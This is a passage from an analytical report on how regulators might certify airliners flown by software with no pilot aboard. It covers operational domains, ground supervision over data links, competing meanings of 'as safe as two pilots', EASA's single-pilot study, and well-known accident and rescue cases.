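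Existing methods of checking a crew would partly carry over to software. The FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), an advisory circular, accepts time-line analysis, which compares the time that tasks take with the time available. It also relies on comparison with a cockpit proven in service, and on flights in which test pilots and airline pilots rate the workload. The deadlines found by time-line analysis apply equally to software, because the time left to avoid a mountain is the same whether a pilot or software is flying. The workload ratings are useless without a crew. Comparison is also weaker, since the FAA says it may be worth less when a new design significantly changes the level of automation. The circular lets the manufacturer propose another method if it can show that the method is valid and reliable.

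No such method exists for command decisions. Rutten and colleagues judged that automation still lacked the critical thinking and grasp of context that a trained pilot brings to an emergency. They cited no test of this, and software has improved quickly since June 2025, so their judgment is weak evidence of what a new system could do. The lack of an agreed measure is a more lasting obstacle, because even an excellent system could not be shown to be good enough without one.

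### Work that no rule lists

Much of a crew's work does not fit neatly under any of the six headings. The workload factors in Appendix D imply some of this work. They include emergencies "in any compartment" that take a crew member away from the controls, and emergencies that lead to others. An applicant would have to derive tasks from these factors.

The system must take over answering calls from the cabin crew. Airliners have smoke detectors in the lavatories and cargo compartments, but people usually notice a burning smell in the seating area first. A pilot who gets a call about a smell asks where it is, what it smells like and whether it is getting stronger. Cabin crew also call about passengers who are ill or violent, and the captain weighs a passenger's condition against the weather, the fuel and the hospitals near each airport. A system could offer the cabin crew a panel with fixed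 choices, which is easy to test but leaves out whatever the designers did not think of. Letting them describe the problem in their own words would cover more situations but be much harder to verify.

Controllers make unusual requests too. One may ask whether the crew can see an aircraft ahead and follow it, or offer a shortcut that leads into a storm visible only on the aircraft's radar. Pilots also learn from calls meant for others. In 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. A pilot on the ground said over the radio that the jet was on the taxiway, and it climbed away after descending to about 60 feet. Automation might have prevented the crew's original mistake, though.

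Crews have the least time when deciding whether to reject a take-off. Up to a calculated speed, V1, the aircraft can still stop on the runway. Stopping close to V1 is dangerous, so pilots are trained to ignore minor warnings and stop only for something like an engine failure, or if the aircraft seems unable to fly. Pilots may base that last judgement on a bang, a vibration or a glimpse of birds. The system's specification would have to state which signals cause a stop at which speeds, and the authority would want evidence on both kinds of error, stopping for a false warning and continuing with a real fault.

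Pilots must also look out of the window. Collision warning systems rely on other aircraft's transponders, so they don't protect against a glider without one, a flock of birds or a truck on the runway. A pilotless aircraft would need detect-and-avoid, meaning sensors and software that find other traffic and steer clear of it in place of the pilot. The FAA considers defining requirements for this an open challenge. The older rule requires pilots to "see and avoid", but it doesn't specify a detection range or success rate that an engineer could design to.

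Two aircraft flying towards each other at 250 knots each close at about 257 metres per second. FAA guidance to pilots allows 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way, during which the gap shrinks by 3.2 kilometres. To be useful in this encounter, a sensor would have to detect a small aircraft at least that far away, even against cloud or low sun. Matching the average pilot might still be easy in many conditions, since people are poor at spotting an aircraft on a collision course, which hardly moves across the windscreen.

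Pilots also use the view outside to check the instruments. A pilot who breaks out of cloud and sees the runway to the left of where the display shows it can abandon the approach. An automated system could make the same comparison using cameras, but the designer would have to specify how large a difference matters and which source the system should trust when fog or a dirty lens may have caused it.

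### Writing the operational domain

The operational domain defines where and when the system may perform the listed tasks. Airliners already have partial versions of such a domain, such as the crosswind limits in the flight manual and the list of equipment that may be broken at departure. Most of the headings for an autonomous airliner's domain can come from the FAA's 1993 circular, which tells manufacturers to vary the route, weather, traffic density, equipment state and failures when they test a crew. The circular also advises them to build scenarios that combine a permitted defect at departure with a further failure in flight, which would be a sensible way to specify the aircraft's state in the domain.

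Each limit must be something the system or the airline can measure. A crosswind limit of 25 knots works because airports measure wind. A limit such as "no severe icing" works only if the aircraft can tell severe icing from moderate icing. A list of approved airports would specify, for each runway, the landing aids, the lighting, the surrounding terrain and the quality of the map data.

Satellite-navigation interference shows why a single limit may be too crude. Jamming drowns out the signal, which a receiver can usually detect. Spoofing replaces it with a false one, so the aircraft may calculate a wrong position with no sign of a fault. An aircraft can fall back on inertial navigation, which calculates position from measured acceleration and typically drifts by about a nautical mile an hour. After two hours, the position is accurate enough for crossing an ocean but far too inaccurate for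 landing, which then needs radio beams from the airport or cameras that recognise the runway. A domain might therefore allow cruise under jamming but require a destination with radio beams. Manufacturers are developing protection against both kinds of interference, but Rutten and colleagues found no public information on it, so outsiders cannot judge how strong a limit it would support.

At the edge of its domain, the system could not hand over to a pilot as an autopilot does, and it could not pull over like a driverless car because an airliner must keep flying until it reaches a runway. The applicant would therefore need two domains, a narrow one in which the aircraft may depart and a wider one in which it can still land safely. The gap between them must cover any plausible change in conditions during the longest flight and diversion. If a crosswind can exceed the forecast by 15 knots, an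 aircraft that can land in 38 knots should not depart for an airport where the forecast crosswind is above 23 knots.

The domain can exclude conditions that an airline can avoid, such as fog at an airport, but not emergencies such as a fire. The FAA acknowledges that unforeseen or uncontrollable events occasionally take aircraft outside the conditions assumed at approval, and that the pilot must then manage with whatever is available. Without a pilot, the system needs a defined behaviour even for conditions it does not recognise, probably to keep the aircraft stable, alert someone and head for the nearest suitable runway.

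### Onboard authority or a supervisor on the ground

An applicant could give the system full authority, or let a supervisor on the ground make some of the decisions over a data link, called the command-and-control (C2) link in the rules for remotely piloted aircraft. Those rules show what authorities require for the second arrangement.

ICAO treats everything at both ends of the link as part of the aircraft system, so its certification standards extend to the remote pilot station, as Freight News reported. Countries are copying ICAO's volume on the link, *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), into national rules, as Fiji did in CAAF's *SD-ATELCOM Vol VI* (2025). The aircraft operator also needs a special certificate, according to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. The FAA similarly wants one system integrator to take responsibility for the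 whole aircraft system, including ground stations and services bought from other companies. A satellite operator's network would thus become part of an airliner's safety case.

Developing standards has been slow even for remotely piloted aircraft. According to Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, written for the international federation of air traffic controllers, an ICAO panel began the work in 2011 and approved the last packages in March. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission has recommended postponing the operating standards from November 2026 to November 2030. Diotalevi led a stress test of the whole package and noted that, at the ICAO secretariat's request, it looked for gaps in the rules but did not examine whether they were safe.

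#### Delay

A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 35,800 kilometres up, takes at least 0.24 seconds to get from the aircraft to the ground. Even a ground supervisor who responds instantly cannot affect the aircraft for at least 0.48 seconds, during which an airliner on approach travels about 34 metres. That delay is too long for correcting a gust just above the runway, but it doesn't matter when choosing a diversion airport. Satellites in lower orbits shorten the signal's trip, but processing and human reaction still add delay.

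Controllers would notice it too, because they space aircraft on the assumption that instructions take effect promptly. Diotalevi reports that remotely piloted aircraft may need wider spacing, especially in the busy airspace around airports. ICAO's panel had assumed that controllers would not have to treat these aircraft differently, and he would regard wider spacing as "a major defeat" for the panel. Wider spacing would also reduce the number of flights an airport could handle, which would give airports and other airlines a reason to object.

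#### Loss of the link

When its command and control (C2) link fails, a remotely piloted aircraft must follow a plan that controllers can predict. Its detect-and-avoid system stays on, and Diotalevi notes that the aircraft might automatically manoeuvre away from a fighter sent to investigate. Interception rules also rely heavily on visual signals between pilots. ICAO's panel has proposed a radio phrase, "LOST C2 LINK", for an intercepted aircraft, and a warning to states about the automatic manoeuvre. An airliner would pose the same difficulty, with passengers' lives at stake.

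As a rough estimate, suppose that a flight needs human judgement once in 1,000 flight hours and that the link to a remote supervisor is down 0.1% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide once in a million hours. To keep wrong decisions below one in a billion hours, the onboard software could get one in 1,000 of these cases wrong, assuming the supervisor never errs. Without a supervisor, it could get only one in a million of all cases needing judgement wrong. The supervisor therefore makes the error rate that the software must be proven to meet about 1,000 times less strict, but the software must still be able to finish the flight alone. The advantage disappears if the same event both creates the emergency and cuts the link, as an electrical fire might.

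Rutten and colleagues similarly thought that on single-pilot flights the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself, and the pilot would mainly add judgement in unforeseen events.

#### Attention

Giving each flight its own supervisor would save an airline little, so the business case depends on one person watching several. If a supervisor has ten flights and each needs attention 1% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 0.4% of the time, or two minutes in an eight-hour shift. Among 100 such supervisors, at least one would have two or more flights needing attention at once about a third of the time. These estimates assume that problems arise independently, but a storm that closes a large airport, or jamming across a region, would affect many of the ten flights together.

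Rutten and colleagues found that researchers do not sufficiently understand how boredom followed by a sudden burst of work affects a ground operator. No publication they found specified the design of the ground station or the training in detail. They did describe a possible shift change in which the new operator watches alongside the old one for the last five to ten minutes. An authority would probably want trials in which a supervisor joins an emergency late and has to understand it in seconds.

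### One flight: smoke after take-off

In a hypothetical flight, a twin-engine airliner with 180 passengers took off six minutes ago. A flight attendant smells burning near the middle of the cabin, but no detector has triggered. A jet with a burst tyre is blocking the departure airport's only runway. The system has authority to fly and land the airliner, and a supervisor on the ground can advise or overrule it.

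The system must first receive the flight attendant's report of smoke. The attendant presses a smoke button and describes the smell over the interphone. Evidence for this step would come from trials that counted missed, delayed and misunderstood reports from working cabin crews in noise and under stress.

Someone or something must then decide whether to act on it. In 1998 the pilots of Swissair Flight 111 noticed an odd smell and at first attributed it to the air conditioning. The aircraft crashed off Nova Scotia about 21 minutes later. Canadian investigators concluded that it could not have landed safely at Halifax even if the crew had diverted at once. A designer could avoid the need for fine judgement with a fixed rule that the aircraft lands as soon as possible whenever smoke has no confirmed harmless cause. That rule is easy to verify, but it would cause unnecessary diversions, which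 carry some risk of their own. The applicant would apply the rule to past smoke reports and show how often it would have diverted the aircraft, and whether it would ever have done so too late.

The aircraft next has to declare an emergency and stop climbing away from help. Radio tests would cover the call. The authority would also want evidence that the system can handle the controller's reply, which might be a question, such as how many people are on board, or an instruction that conflicts with a turn the aircraft has already begun.

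Choosing the runway is the hardest decision. The nearest open airport is 25 nautical miles away and has a short runway, while a larger one with a full fire service is 60 nautical miles away. At 240 knots the flying times are about 6 and 15 minutes, plus a few more to slow down and line up. The aircraft is still heavy with fuel, so it needs more runway than usual, and rain would add to the stopping distance. The nearer airport may also not be on the approved list, in which case the system would have to operate outside its normal domain to save nine minutes.

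The system also needs to know why a runway is closed. In an emergency, a captain might land on a runway that had closed for the night or for lack of staff, because US rules let the pilot in command break any rule as far as the emergency requires. The captain could not land on one blocked by a disabled jet. A database entry reading "closed" could mean either, so the system needs the reason too. The applicant also has to decide whether software may use the captain's power to break rules. As evidence, the authority could ask for thousands of varied cases, with experienced captains judging the choices without knowing whether a person or the system made them. It should expect the captains to disagree in some cases, which makes it harder to define a wrong answer.

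The smoke checklist calls for cutting power to equipment that may be burning. Pilots can switch off much of this equipment and fly by hand on basic instruments. An autonomous aircraft might cut power to its own flight computers or to the antenna that connects it to the supervisor. The applicant would have to isolate each electrical supply in turn on a ground rig and demonstrate that the remaining equipment could still navigate and land the aircraft. Cutting the link at every stage of the simulated flight would show whether the system continues with the last agreed plan or switches to a different one.

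If passengers must evacuate after landing, the aircraft has to stop on the runway instead of taxiing to a gate, and the engines must shut down before anyone uses the slides. Flight attendants can start an evacuation if the danger is obvious, but they normally wait for the captain and have no controls for the engines. The applicant would need to show in trials that the attendants could order the shutdown from the cabin, that a single mistaken press could not trigger it in flight, and that the doors on the same side as a fire stayed shut.

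## What it means to be as safe as two pilots

Each test in the smoke example needs a pass mark, such as how often the system may mishear a flight attendant or choose a poor runway. The usual standard is that the system must be at least as safe as two pilots. EASA's rulemaking task for reduced-crew operations calls for "at least an equivalent level of safety" to today's crews. People interpret this standard in at least three ways, and a system could meet one interpretation and fail another.

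### Three readings of the standard

Under the failure-probability reading, the system is safe enough if it meets paragraph 25.1309, which engineers know how to apply. But that paragraph deals with failures, and software can work exactly as its designers intended and still choose a runway that is too short.

Under the accident-rate reading, pilotless flights must have a fatal accident rate no higher than that of two-pilot flights today. Passengers would probably understand the standard this way. The standard lets a system be worse than pilots at some things if it is better at others.

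Under the event-by-event reading, the system must do at least as well as a good crew in every class of event, including engine failure, smoke, wind shear and false position signals. Better performance in one class can't make up for worse performance in another.

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted eight fatal accidents from all causes in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about one in 4.8 million. If the average flight lasts two and a half hours, that is roughly eight per 100 million flight hours.

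The design target for all of an aircraft's systems together, one accident per ten million hours, is looser than this, because it equals ten per 100 million. Regulators set it decades ago, when airliners had about one fatal accident per million hours. A pilotless airliner whose systems only just met the target would therefore be more dangerous than today's flights, even before anyone counted collisions, storms or bad decisions. (Real designs usually do better than the limit.)

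The table compares two-pilot flights with three hypothetical systems. The total of eight for two-pilot flights comes from the estimate above, and the other numbers are invented.

| Fatal accidents per 100 million hours | Two pilots | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of the aircraft's systems, including the automation | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistakes on flights with no serious fault | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
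| Emergencies nobody foresaw | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Failure-probability reading | | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Accident-rate reading | | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Event-by-event reading | | Fail | Pass | Fail |

System A has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit of one in a billion per hour. System B has one, with a probability of one in 100 million per hour, ten times the limit, yet it halves the number of accidents. System C has ten conditions at the limit and never makes an ordinary mistake, but it loses three times as many aircraft as pilots do in situations nobody planned for.

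An authority following present rules would reject System B, the safest of the three. It would have some reason to, because applicants can check the limit on each failure condition in advance but not the total risk. System C is a harder case because it would save lives overall, but some passengers would die in emergencies that a crew would probably have survived, and their families would know it.

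### Why the baseline is hard to measure

Fatal accidents are so rare that the yearly count varies widely. IATA counted one in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. If the true average were five a year, chance alone would produce two or fewer in about one year out of eight, and eight or more about as often. Averaging over a decade reduces this variation but includes older aircraft that a new airliner would never compete with.

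The accident rate also depends on what counts as an accident and which airlines are included. ICAO's rate for 2024 was roughly twice IATA's, mainly because ICAO includes cases where someone was badly hurt, for example in turbulence, but the aircraft was undamaged. Airlines based in Africa had around ten times as many accidents per flight that year as those based in Europe. An applicant could make almost any system look as safe as two pilots by choosing the right comparison, so the authority would have to set the baseline before it saw the results. The most sensible baseline is probably the accident rate of recent aircraft types flown by well-regulated airlines on the kinds of route the new system would serve.

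IATA also leaves out deliberate acts. Its count of 136 accident deaths in 2015 excluded the 150 people who died when a Germanwings co-pilot flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain. The exclusion makes sense for studying accidental causes, but it is a mistake when comparing flights with and without pilots, because a pilot's deliberate crash is one of the few risks that removing pilots certainly eliminates.

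The largest gap in the data is in flights that crews saved. Investigators study a fatal accident for a year or more, but a flight that a pilot rescued may leave only a maintenance entry or a voluntary report.

Some evidence about those flights comes from observers who sit in the cockpit during ordinary airline trips and record what the crew has to deal with. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 report on cockpit automation by a working group of FAA and industry specialists, used such records. In those records, crews handled an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights.

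Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA compared the accident record with the estimate that crews deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights. Between 2007 and 2016, jets made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, a commonly quoted share, it contributed to about 310. Crews would have dealt with malfunctions on nearly 49 million flights, which means they did so without an accident about 157,000 times for each accident involving human error.

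This usefully corrects the habit of counting only errors, but 157,000 is not a count of rescues. Many of the malfunctions were minor, and some aircraft would have landed safely if nobody had touched anything. Software already handles many faults. An authority needs to know how many flights would have crashed without a pilot, but nobody has that figure. The NASA group also interviewed pilots and controllers and searched incident reports and flight data for what people did to keep flights safe, such as slowing down early because the approach looked likely to go wrong. Airlines' monitoring programmes mostly look for flights that exceeded some limit.

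The comparison depends heavily on how many flights crews save, which is unknown. Suppose that crews' mistakes cause five fatal accidents per 100 million hours and that software would prevent all five. If crews also save 100 flights in those hours that would otherwise have crashed, the software must save at least 95 of them to be as safe. If crews save 1,000, it must save at least 995.

### Rescues and losses

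Each side in the debate about crews has its favourite flights, and most of them turn out to be less one-sided than their reputation.

In 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart in cruise. Debris and vibration disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with no flight controls. They steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived. The manufacturer had considered the loss of all three systems so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. If "as safe as two pilots" is read only as a failure probability, it leaves out events like this. However, the crew had help from a DC-10 instructor who happened to be travelling as a passenger and who worked the throttles. After the crew had shown that a landing might depend on engine thrust alone,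 NASA wrote software to control an aircraft that way, and in 1995 it landed an MD-11.

In 2009 US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later the captain landed the Airbus A320 in the Hudson River, and all 155 people survived. In the investigators' simulations, pilots who turned back towards an airport immediately sometimes reached a runway, but an attempt that allowed 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do failed. A computer would need less time than that, but it would need an accurate estimate of how far the aircraft could glide. If no runway was in reach, its designers would have had to anticipate landing on a river.

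Qantas Flight 32 is the best example of a crew handling a confusing emergency. In 2010, an engine on the Airbus A380 burst after take-off from Singapore and damaged many systems. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through a stream of fault messages before landing, and none of the 469 people aboard was hurt. The cockpit held five pilots, including two senior captains who were there to carry out checks, so the flight is weak evidence of what two pilots would have done and even weaker evidence of what one would have done.

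Air France Flight 447 is usually the first case that supporters of automation cite. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors of the Airbus A330 over the Atlantic in 2009, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and the crew never recovered. All 228 people died. Holding the existing pitch and thrust for a minute would probably have prevented the accident, and software can do that easily. But the automation had disconnected first, leaving a startled crew to handle the problem at night. Crews on a dozen or so earlier flights had coped with the same sensor failure, but those flights entered the record only because French investigators studied them after the crash.

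On the Germanwings flight, the co-pilot waited until the captain left for a break, then locked him out of the cockpit. This was a deliberate act rather than a problem of skill or workload, and having two pilots protects against such acts only when both are in the cockpit.

These flights cannot settle the comparison, because people remember them for being extraordinary. They are still useful as scenarios. An authority could reasonably ask any applicant to run all five, with variations, and explain what the system would have done.

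### One pilot against two in a simulator

Experiments avoid selective memory because researchers can give different crews the same failure. Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA, working with the FAA, did this in *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (2017). Airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator through normal flights and system failures, with two pilots at the controls, with one of the two resting, or with one pilot alone.

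Pilots had a significantly higher workload when flying alone, and they judged both safety and their own performance to be worse. They still overcame the failure in every case, whatever the crew size. The study could not have measured a difference in accident rates, because a few dozen pilots are too few to show an outcome that happens once in 1,000 emergencies. It also used a cockpit designed for two people, so it provides little evidence about a cockpit designed for one.

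### EASA's study of a lone pilot in cruise

The most thorough attempt to test equivalence concerned extended minimum crew operations, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. Airbus and Dassault approached EASA about this between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. Their proposal barred pilots with medical conditions or too few flying hours from being alone in the cockpit, Reuters reported in *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*. The manufacturers were confident they could meet the safety objective, according to EASA's project leaflet, *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*.

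EASA wanted its own assessment before it changed any rules. It gave a €930,000 contract to the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), which worked with the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and three smaller partners. The results appeared in June 2025, and Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) brought them together in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

The researchers first described how two pilots handle each situation that can arise in a flight, from a change of altitude to a hijacking. They then asked what would change in about two dozen of these situations if one pilot were asleep. For evidence, they reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots, and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

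#### Incapacitation

If an airline pilot falls ill today, the second pilot can take over, but with only one pilot the same illness could destroy the aircraft. Aviation doctors use a rule of thumb called the 1% rule, under which an airline pilot may have at most a 1% chance per year of sudden incapacitation. A year has 8,760 hours, so that is about one in a million per hour. Only about a tenth of flying time is so close to the ground that a collapse is immediately dangerous, and the rule assumes that the second pilot fails to recover the aircraft in one such case in 100. Multiplying one in a million by a tenth and by a hundredth gives one in a billion per hour, the same figure that the design rules set for a catastrophic failure condition.

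Without the second pilot, the hazard goes back to about one in a million, because an aircraft with no conscious pilot will eventually crash wherever the collapse occurred. Automation that takes over and lands would have to succeed 999 times out of 1,000 to restore the original figure. American accident data from the 1980s are consistent with this. Rutten and colleagues' report on single-pilot flight cites 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and in every case the other pilot landed safely. It also cites 32 incapacitations in on-demand operations such as charters, in which 32 people died, all of them on single-pilot flights.

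Partial incapacitation is much more common and harder to detect. In the survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. That figure relies on memory and probably includes severe tiredness, since the survey did not define the term. In a 1971 simulation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. The team found no instrument that could match another pilot at detecting all kinds of impairment, and thought that pilots would not accept intrusive sensors such as those that record brain activity. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but the pilot might then be unconscious for nearly that long before anyone knew.

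#### Fatigue and sleep inertia

In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They also reported boredom throughout. The percentage is rough because there were few participants.

The sleeping pilot is also a problem, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. European guidance on the short naps pilots may already take in their seats allows 45 minutes of rest, then 20 minutes of recovery before the pilot takes the controls. The manufacturers planned solo periods of two to two and a half hours. In the A350 experiment, most participants found it difficult to keep the newly woken pilot from working for a fixed recovery time, and some called the rule unrealistic, especially if that pilot was the captain.

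Loss of cabin pressure leaves the least time. At 35,000 feet a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible.

In a result that favoured the manufacturers, crews responded to an engine fire just as well after an interrupted solo period as without one. But the solo period had been interrupted for another reason, and the resting pilot was already awake and had been in the cockpit for less than three minutes when the fire started. The experiment did not test the worst case, in which the fire itself wakes the pilot. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again after the interruption.

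#### Cross-checking

Two pilots catch each other's mistakes. In the A350 experiment, a lone pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only when the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. This is a single case, but this kind of error would not show up as a failure in any system. The researchers expected automation to check some predictable tasks, but found no technical or procedural substitute for a second pilot's checks on the rest.

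Toilet breaks were also a difficulty, because a lone pilot has to stay strapped in and healthy pilots go a little over two hours on average between visits.

#### The finding and its limits

The researchers concluded that nobody could currently show that solo cruise was as safe as normal operations. EASA added that the study took the current cockpit design as its reference and that the conclusion held "within the limits of the research". The team did only a preliminary analysis of flying with a single pilot for the whole flight, and found that pilot incapacitation, cross-checking, pilot inactivity and the ground link remained unresolved.

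In effect, the researchers applied the event-by-event reading. For each scenario, they asked what the lone pilot lacked and what would have to replace it. They based their conclusion on situations in which nobody could show equivalence. They did not estimate an overall accident rate or weigh losses in some scenarios against possible gains in others, such as better-rested pilots at landing. They left open whether pilots would be better rested.

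The finding also reflects a lack of evidence. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to detect incapacitation, support handover briefings or reduce workload, so the team could not judge whether those systems worked. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots' unions, said the key finding "could not be clearer", FLYER reported. No one has shown solo cruise to be as safe as cruise with two pilots, but the study did not show that it would be less safe in a cockpit designed for it.

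#### The conditions for reopening the question

EASA said that a "smart cockpit" might change its view. This cockpit would reduce workload through new functions, monitor the crew's performance, alertness and possible incapacitation, and address security threats. Manufacturers would first have to prove the safety benefit with data from normal two-pilot flights. This condition is demanding but helpful, because the new equipment would build up flying hours while two pilots were there to catch its errors.

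EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*), and its rulemaking now focuses on the smart cockpit for two pilots. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expected that Airbus's advanced automation projects might stay in research for some years as a result. EASA does not appear to have reopened the question in 2026.

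The FAA's main step that year, by contrast, was to withdraw the exemption for single-pilot Cessna Citations. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the withdrawal followed what the agency called "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions. The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) also lists fatal accidents among the reasons. The FAA had granted the exemption on the assumption that operators would follow those conditions. A claim of equivalence that depends on procedures holds only if people follow them, which is a point in favour of software, although airlines could still neglect its maintenance.

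### From one pilot to none

Even if one pilot is less safe than two, having no pilot is not necessarily less safe than having one, because the hazards do not simply increase with each pilot removed.

| Hazard | One pilot alone in cruise | No pilot aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Illness, fatigue, sleep inertia | The central problem | Gone from the aircraft, though a ground supervisor can still be tired or ill |
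| Deliberate crash by a pilot | Easier, because the other pilot is routinely out of the cockpit | Gone, but an attacker may target the software or the data link |
| Unnoticed mistakes | No cross-check until the other pilot returns | No human cross-check aboard at any time |
| Unforeseen emergency | One person decides, with help some minutes away | Software decides, perhaps with a supervisor on the ground |
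| Time to cope without help | Usually up to about 35 minutes | Until landing, possibly several hours |

Most of the hazards that worried EASA's researchers belong in the first two rows, so their study is not evidence that pilotless flight is unsafe. It does not help the applicant much either, because the researchers found no substitute for a second pilot against the hazards in the lower rows, and removing the remaining pilot makes those hazards worse.

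Cross-checking also works differently between computers than between pilots. Two pilots can make the same mistake, but they have different eyes and memories, and usually some different training. Two computers that receive the same false position signal, or run programs written from the same flawed specification, will make the same error, so comparing their outputs won't reveal it. A run-time monitor could do part of the second pilot's work if it were truly independent of the system it monitors.

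A single pilot may even be an awkward stopping point. The aircraft would already have to be able to fly itself, so the pilot would add little besides judgement, while introducing the risks of boredom, illness and, very rarely, malice. Whether the judgement is worth those risks depends on how often a flight needs it, which nobody has measured.

### The unions' case and the reply

The International Transport Workers' Federation announced in a December 2026 press release, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, that it had joined a campaign led by ALPA and the international pilots' federation. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, gave three reasons for having two pilots: each can catch the other's errors, they can divide the work in an emergency, and one can still fly if the other collapses. The EASA-commissioned study supports all three, at least for current cockpits.

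The case for keeping two pilots is strongest on the burden of proof. Airline flying with two pilots is extremely safe, and nobody has measured how much of that safety the pilots supply. The main reason for change is money, though the industry also cites a pilot shortage. It is therefore reasonable to require those who want smaller crews to prove that they would be as safe. The pilots' union ALPA warned in *RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews had not ended when EASA changed its timetable.

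More specifically, the ECA asks for regulators independent of the manufacturers and a transparent analysis that includes outside experts and airline pilots. The EASA project did consult pilots' associations, through a group that also included airlines, controllers and manufacturers, but it was less open to the public. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that, because the subject was sensitive, EASA asked the team to stop promoting its own website and decided against appearances at public events. The technical reports are public, which matters more, but a project on removing pilots would have benefited from more openness.

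Pilots' unions have jobs at stake, but that does not make their arguments wrong. Supporters of automation would do better to reply that most of the evidence concerns one tired person in a cockpit built for two, and that two of Ambrosi's three reasons are much weaker against a computer, which does not get ill and can usually handle a sudden rise in workload. The unions would then have to rely on cross-checking and judgement, which were always the most interesting part of their case, but they also lack figures for these.

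### The case for automation and the reply

The opposing argument starts from the share of accidents that involve human error. Pilots can lose their temper, misread an altimeter when tired or lock a captain out of the cockpit, and software does not fail in these ways. Most flights are routine, so even a small safety improvement on them could outweigh poor performance in rare emergencies, as it does for System C in the table. When one aircraft meets an emergency that nobody foresaw, engineers can also update the software on every other aircraft to respond to it, whereas each pilot has to learn the response separately.

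Manufacturers have so far made narrower claims. Airbus has argued that solo cruise would let pilots organise their time in the cockpit better. Before the study's results came out, Andrea Boiardi, a manager at EASA, thought the newest aircraft, such as the A350, might suit solo cruise because they exceed the minimum certification standards, according to AviTrader. Neither claim is about pilotless flight.

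The share of accidents attributed to human error doesn't account for the accidents that pilots prevent. Investigators attribute an accident to the crew when the crew was the last defence that failed. Removing pilots removes both their errors and their rescues. It also shifts some errors to designers, whose mistakes can affect every aircraft at once, as the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed. Sharing what one aircraft learns across the fleet carries the same risk, because a faulty update reaches every aircraft as quickly as a good one.

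This reply doesn't show that automation would be less safe. An applicant could gather evidence either way by testing crews and the system on the same emergencies and publishing both sets of results, including cases where the crews did better.

### Choosing a reading

An authority that insisted on the event-by-event reading would have to define both the classes of event and a good crew. "Engine failure" is a class, but so is "engine failure at night over mountains with a sick passenger", and if the classes are narrow enough, any system will do worse than a good crew in at least one of them. A good crew is not the same as an average one. If the standard is a captain at the top of the profession, today's two-pilot flights would regularly fail to meet it.

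The accident-rate reading is attractive because it counts lives, but an authority cannot check it before service, and a system could meet it yet perform very badly in certain emergencies. A workable standard would probably combine the three readings. The applicant would meet the existing failure probabilities, show an expected accident rate clearly below that of comparable two-pilot flights, and perform within a stated margin of ordinary qualified crews on a list of event classes fixed in advance. The margin could be wider for very rare events than for common ones. Setting it is as much a political decision as a technical one, because it determines how many deaths to accept in emergencies that pilots could have handled, in exchange for avoiding deaths from pilots' mistakes.

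## Analysing failures when no pilot can step in

Engineers use an established method, the system safety assessment, to check whether a design meets the failure-probability limits in paragraph 25.1309. Most of the method would carry over to an airliner without pilots, but it relies on the crew at several points, usually without quantifying how much. An applicant would have to find each of those points and replace the crew's role with an automatic function.

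### The assessment, step by step

Manufacturers commonly follow two guides from SAE International, an engineering standards body. ARP4754B covers how to plan and control the development of an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761A covers how to assess their safety. The FAA accepts both as ways to show compliance when applicants apply them correctly, according to *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, a notice it signed in March 2026. ARP4761A contains six assessments, three for the whole aircraft and three for its individual systems. At each level, engineers work out what could go wrong, check whether the proposed design could meet the safety limits, and then check whether the finished design does. They repeat the work as the design changes.

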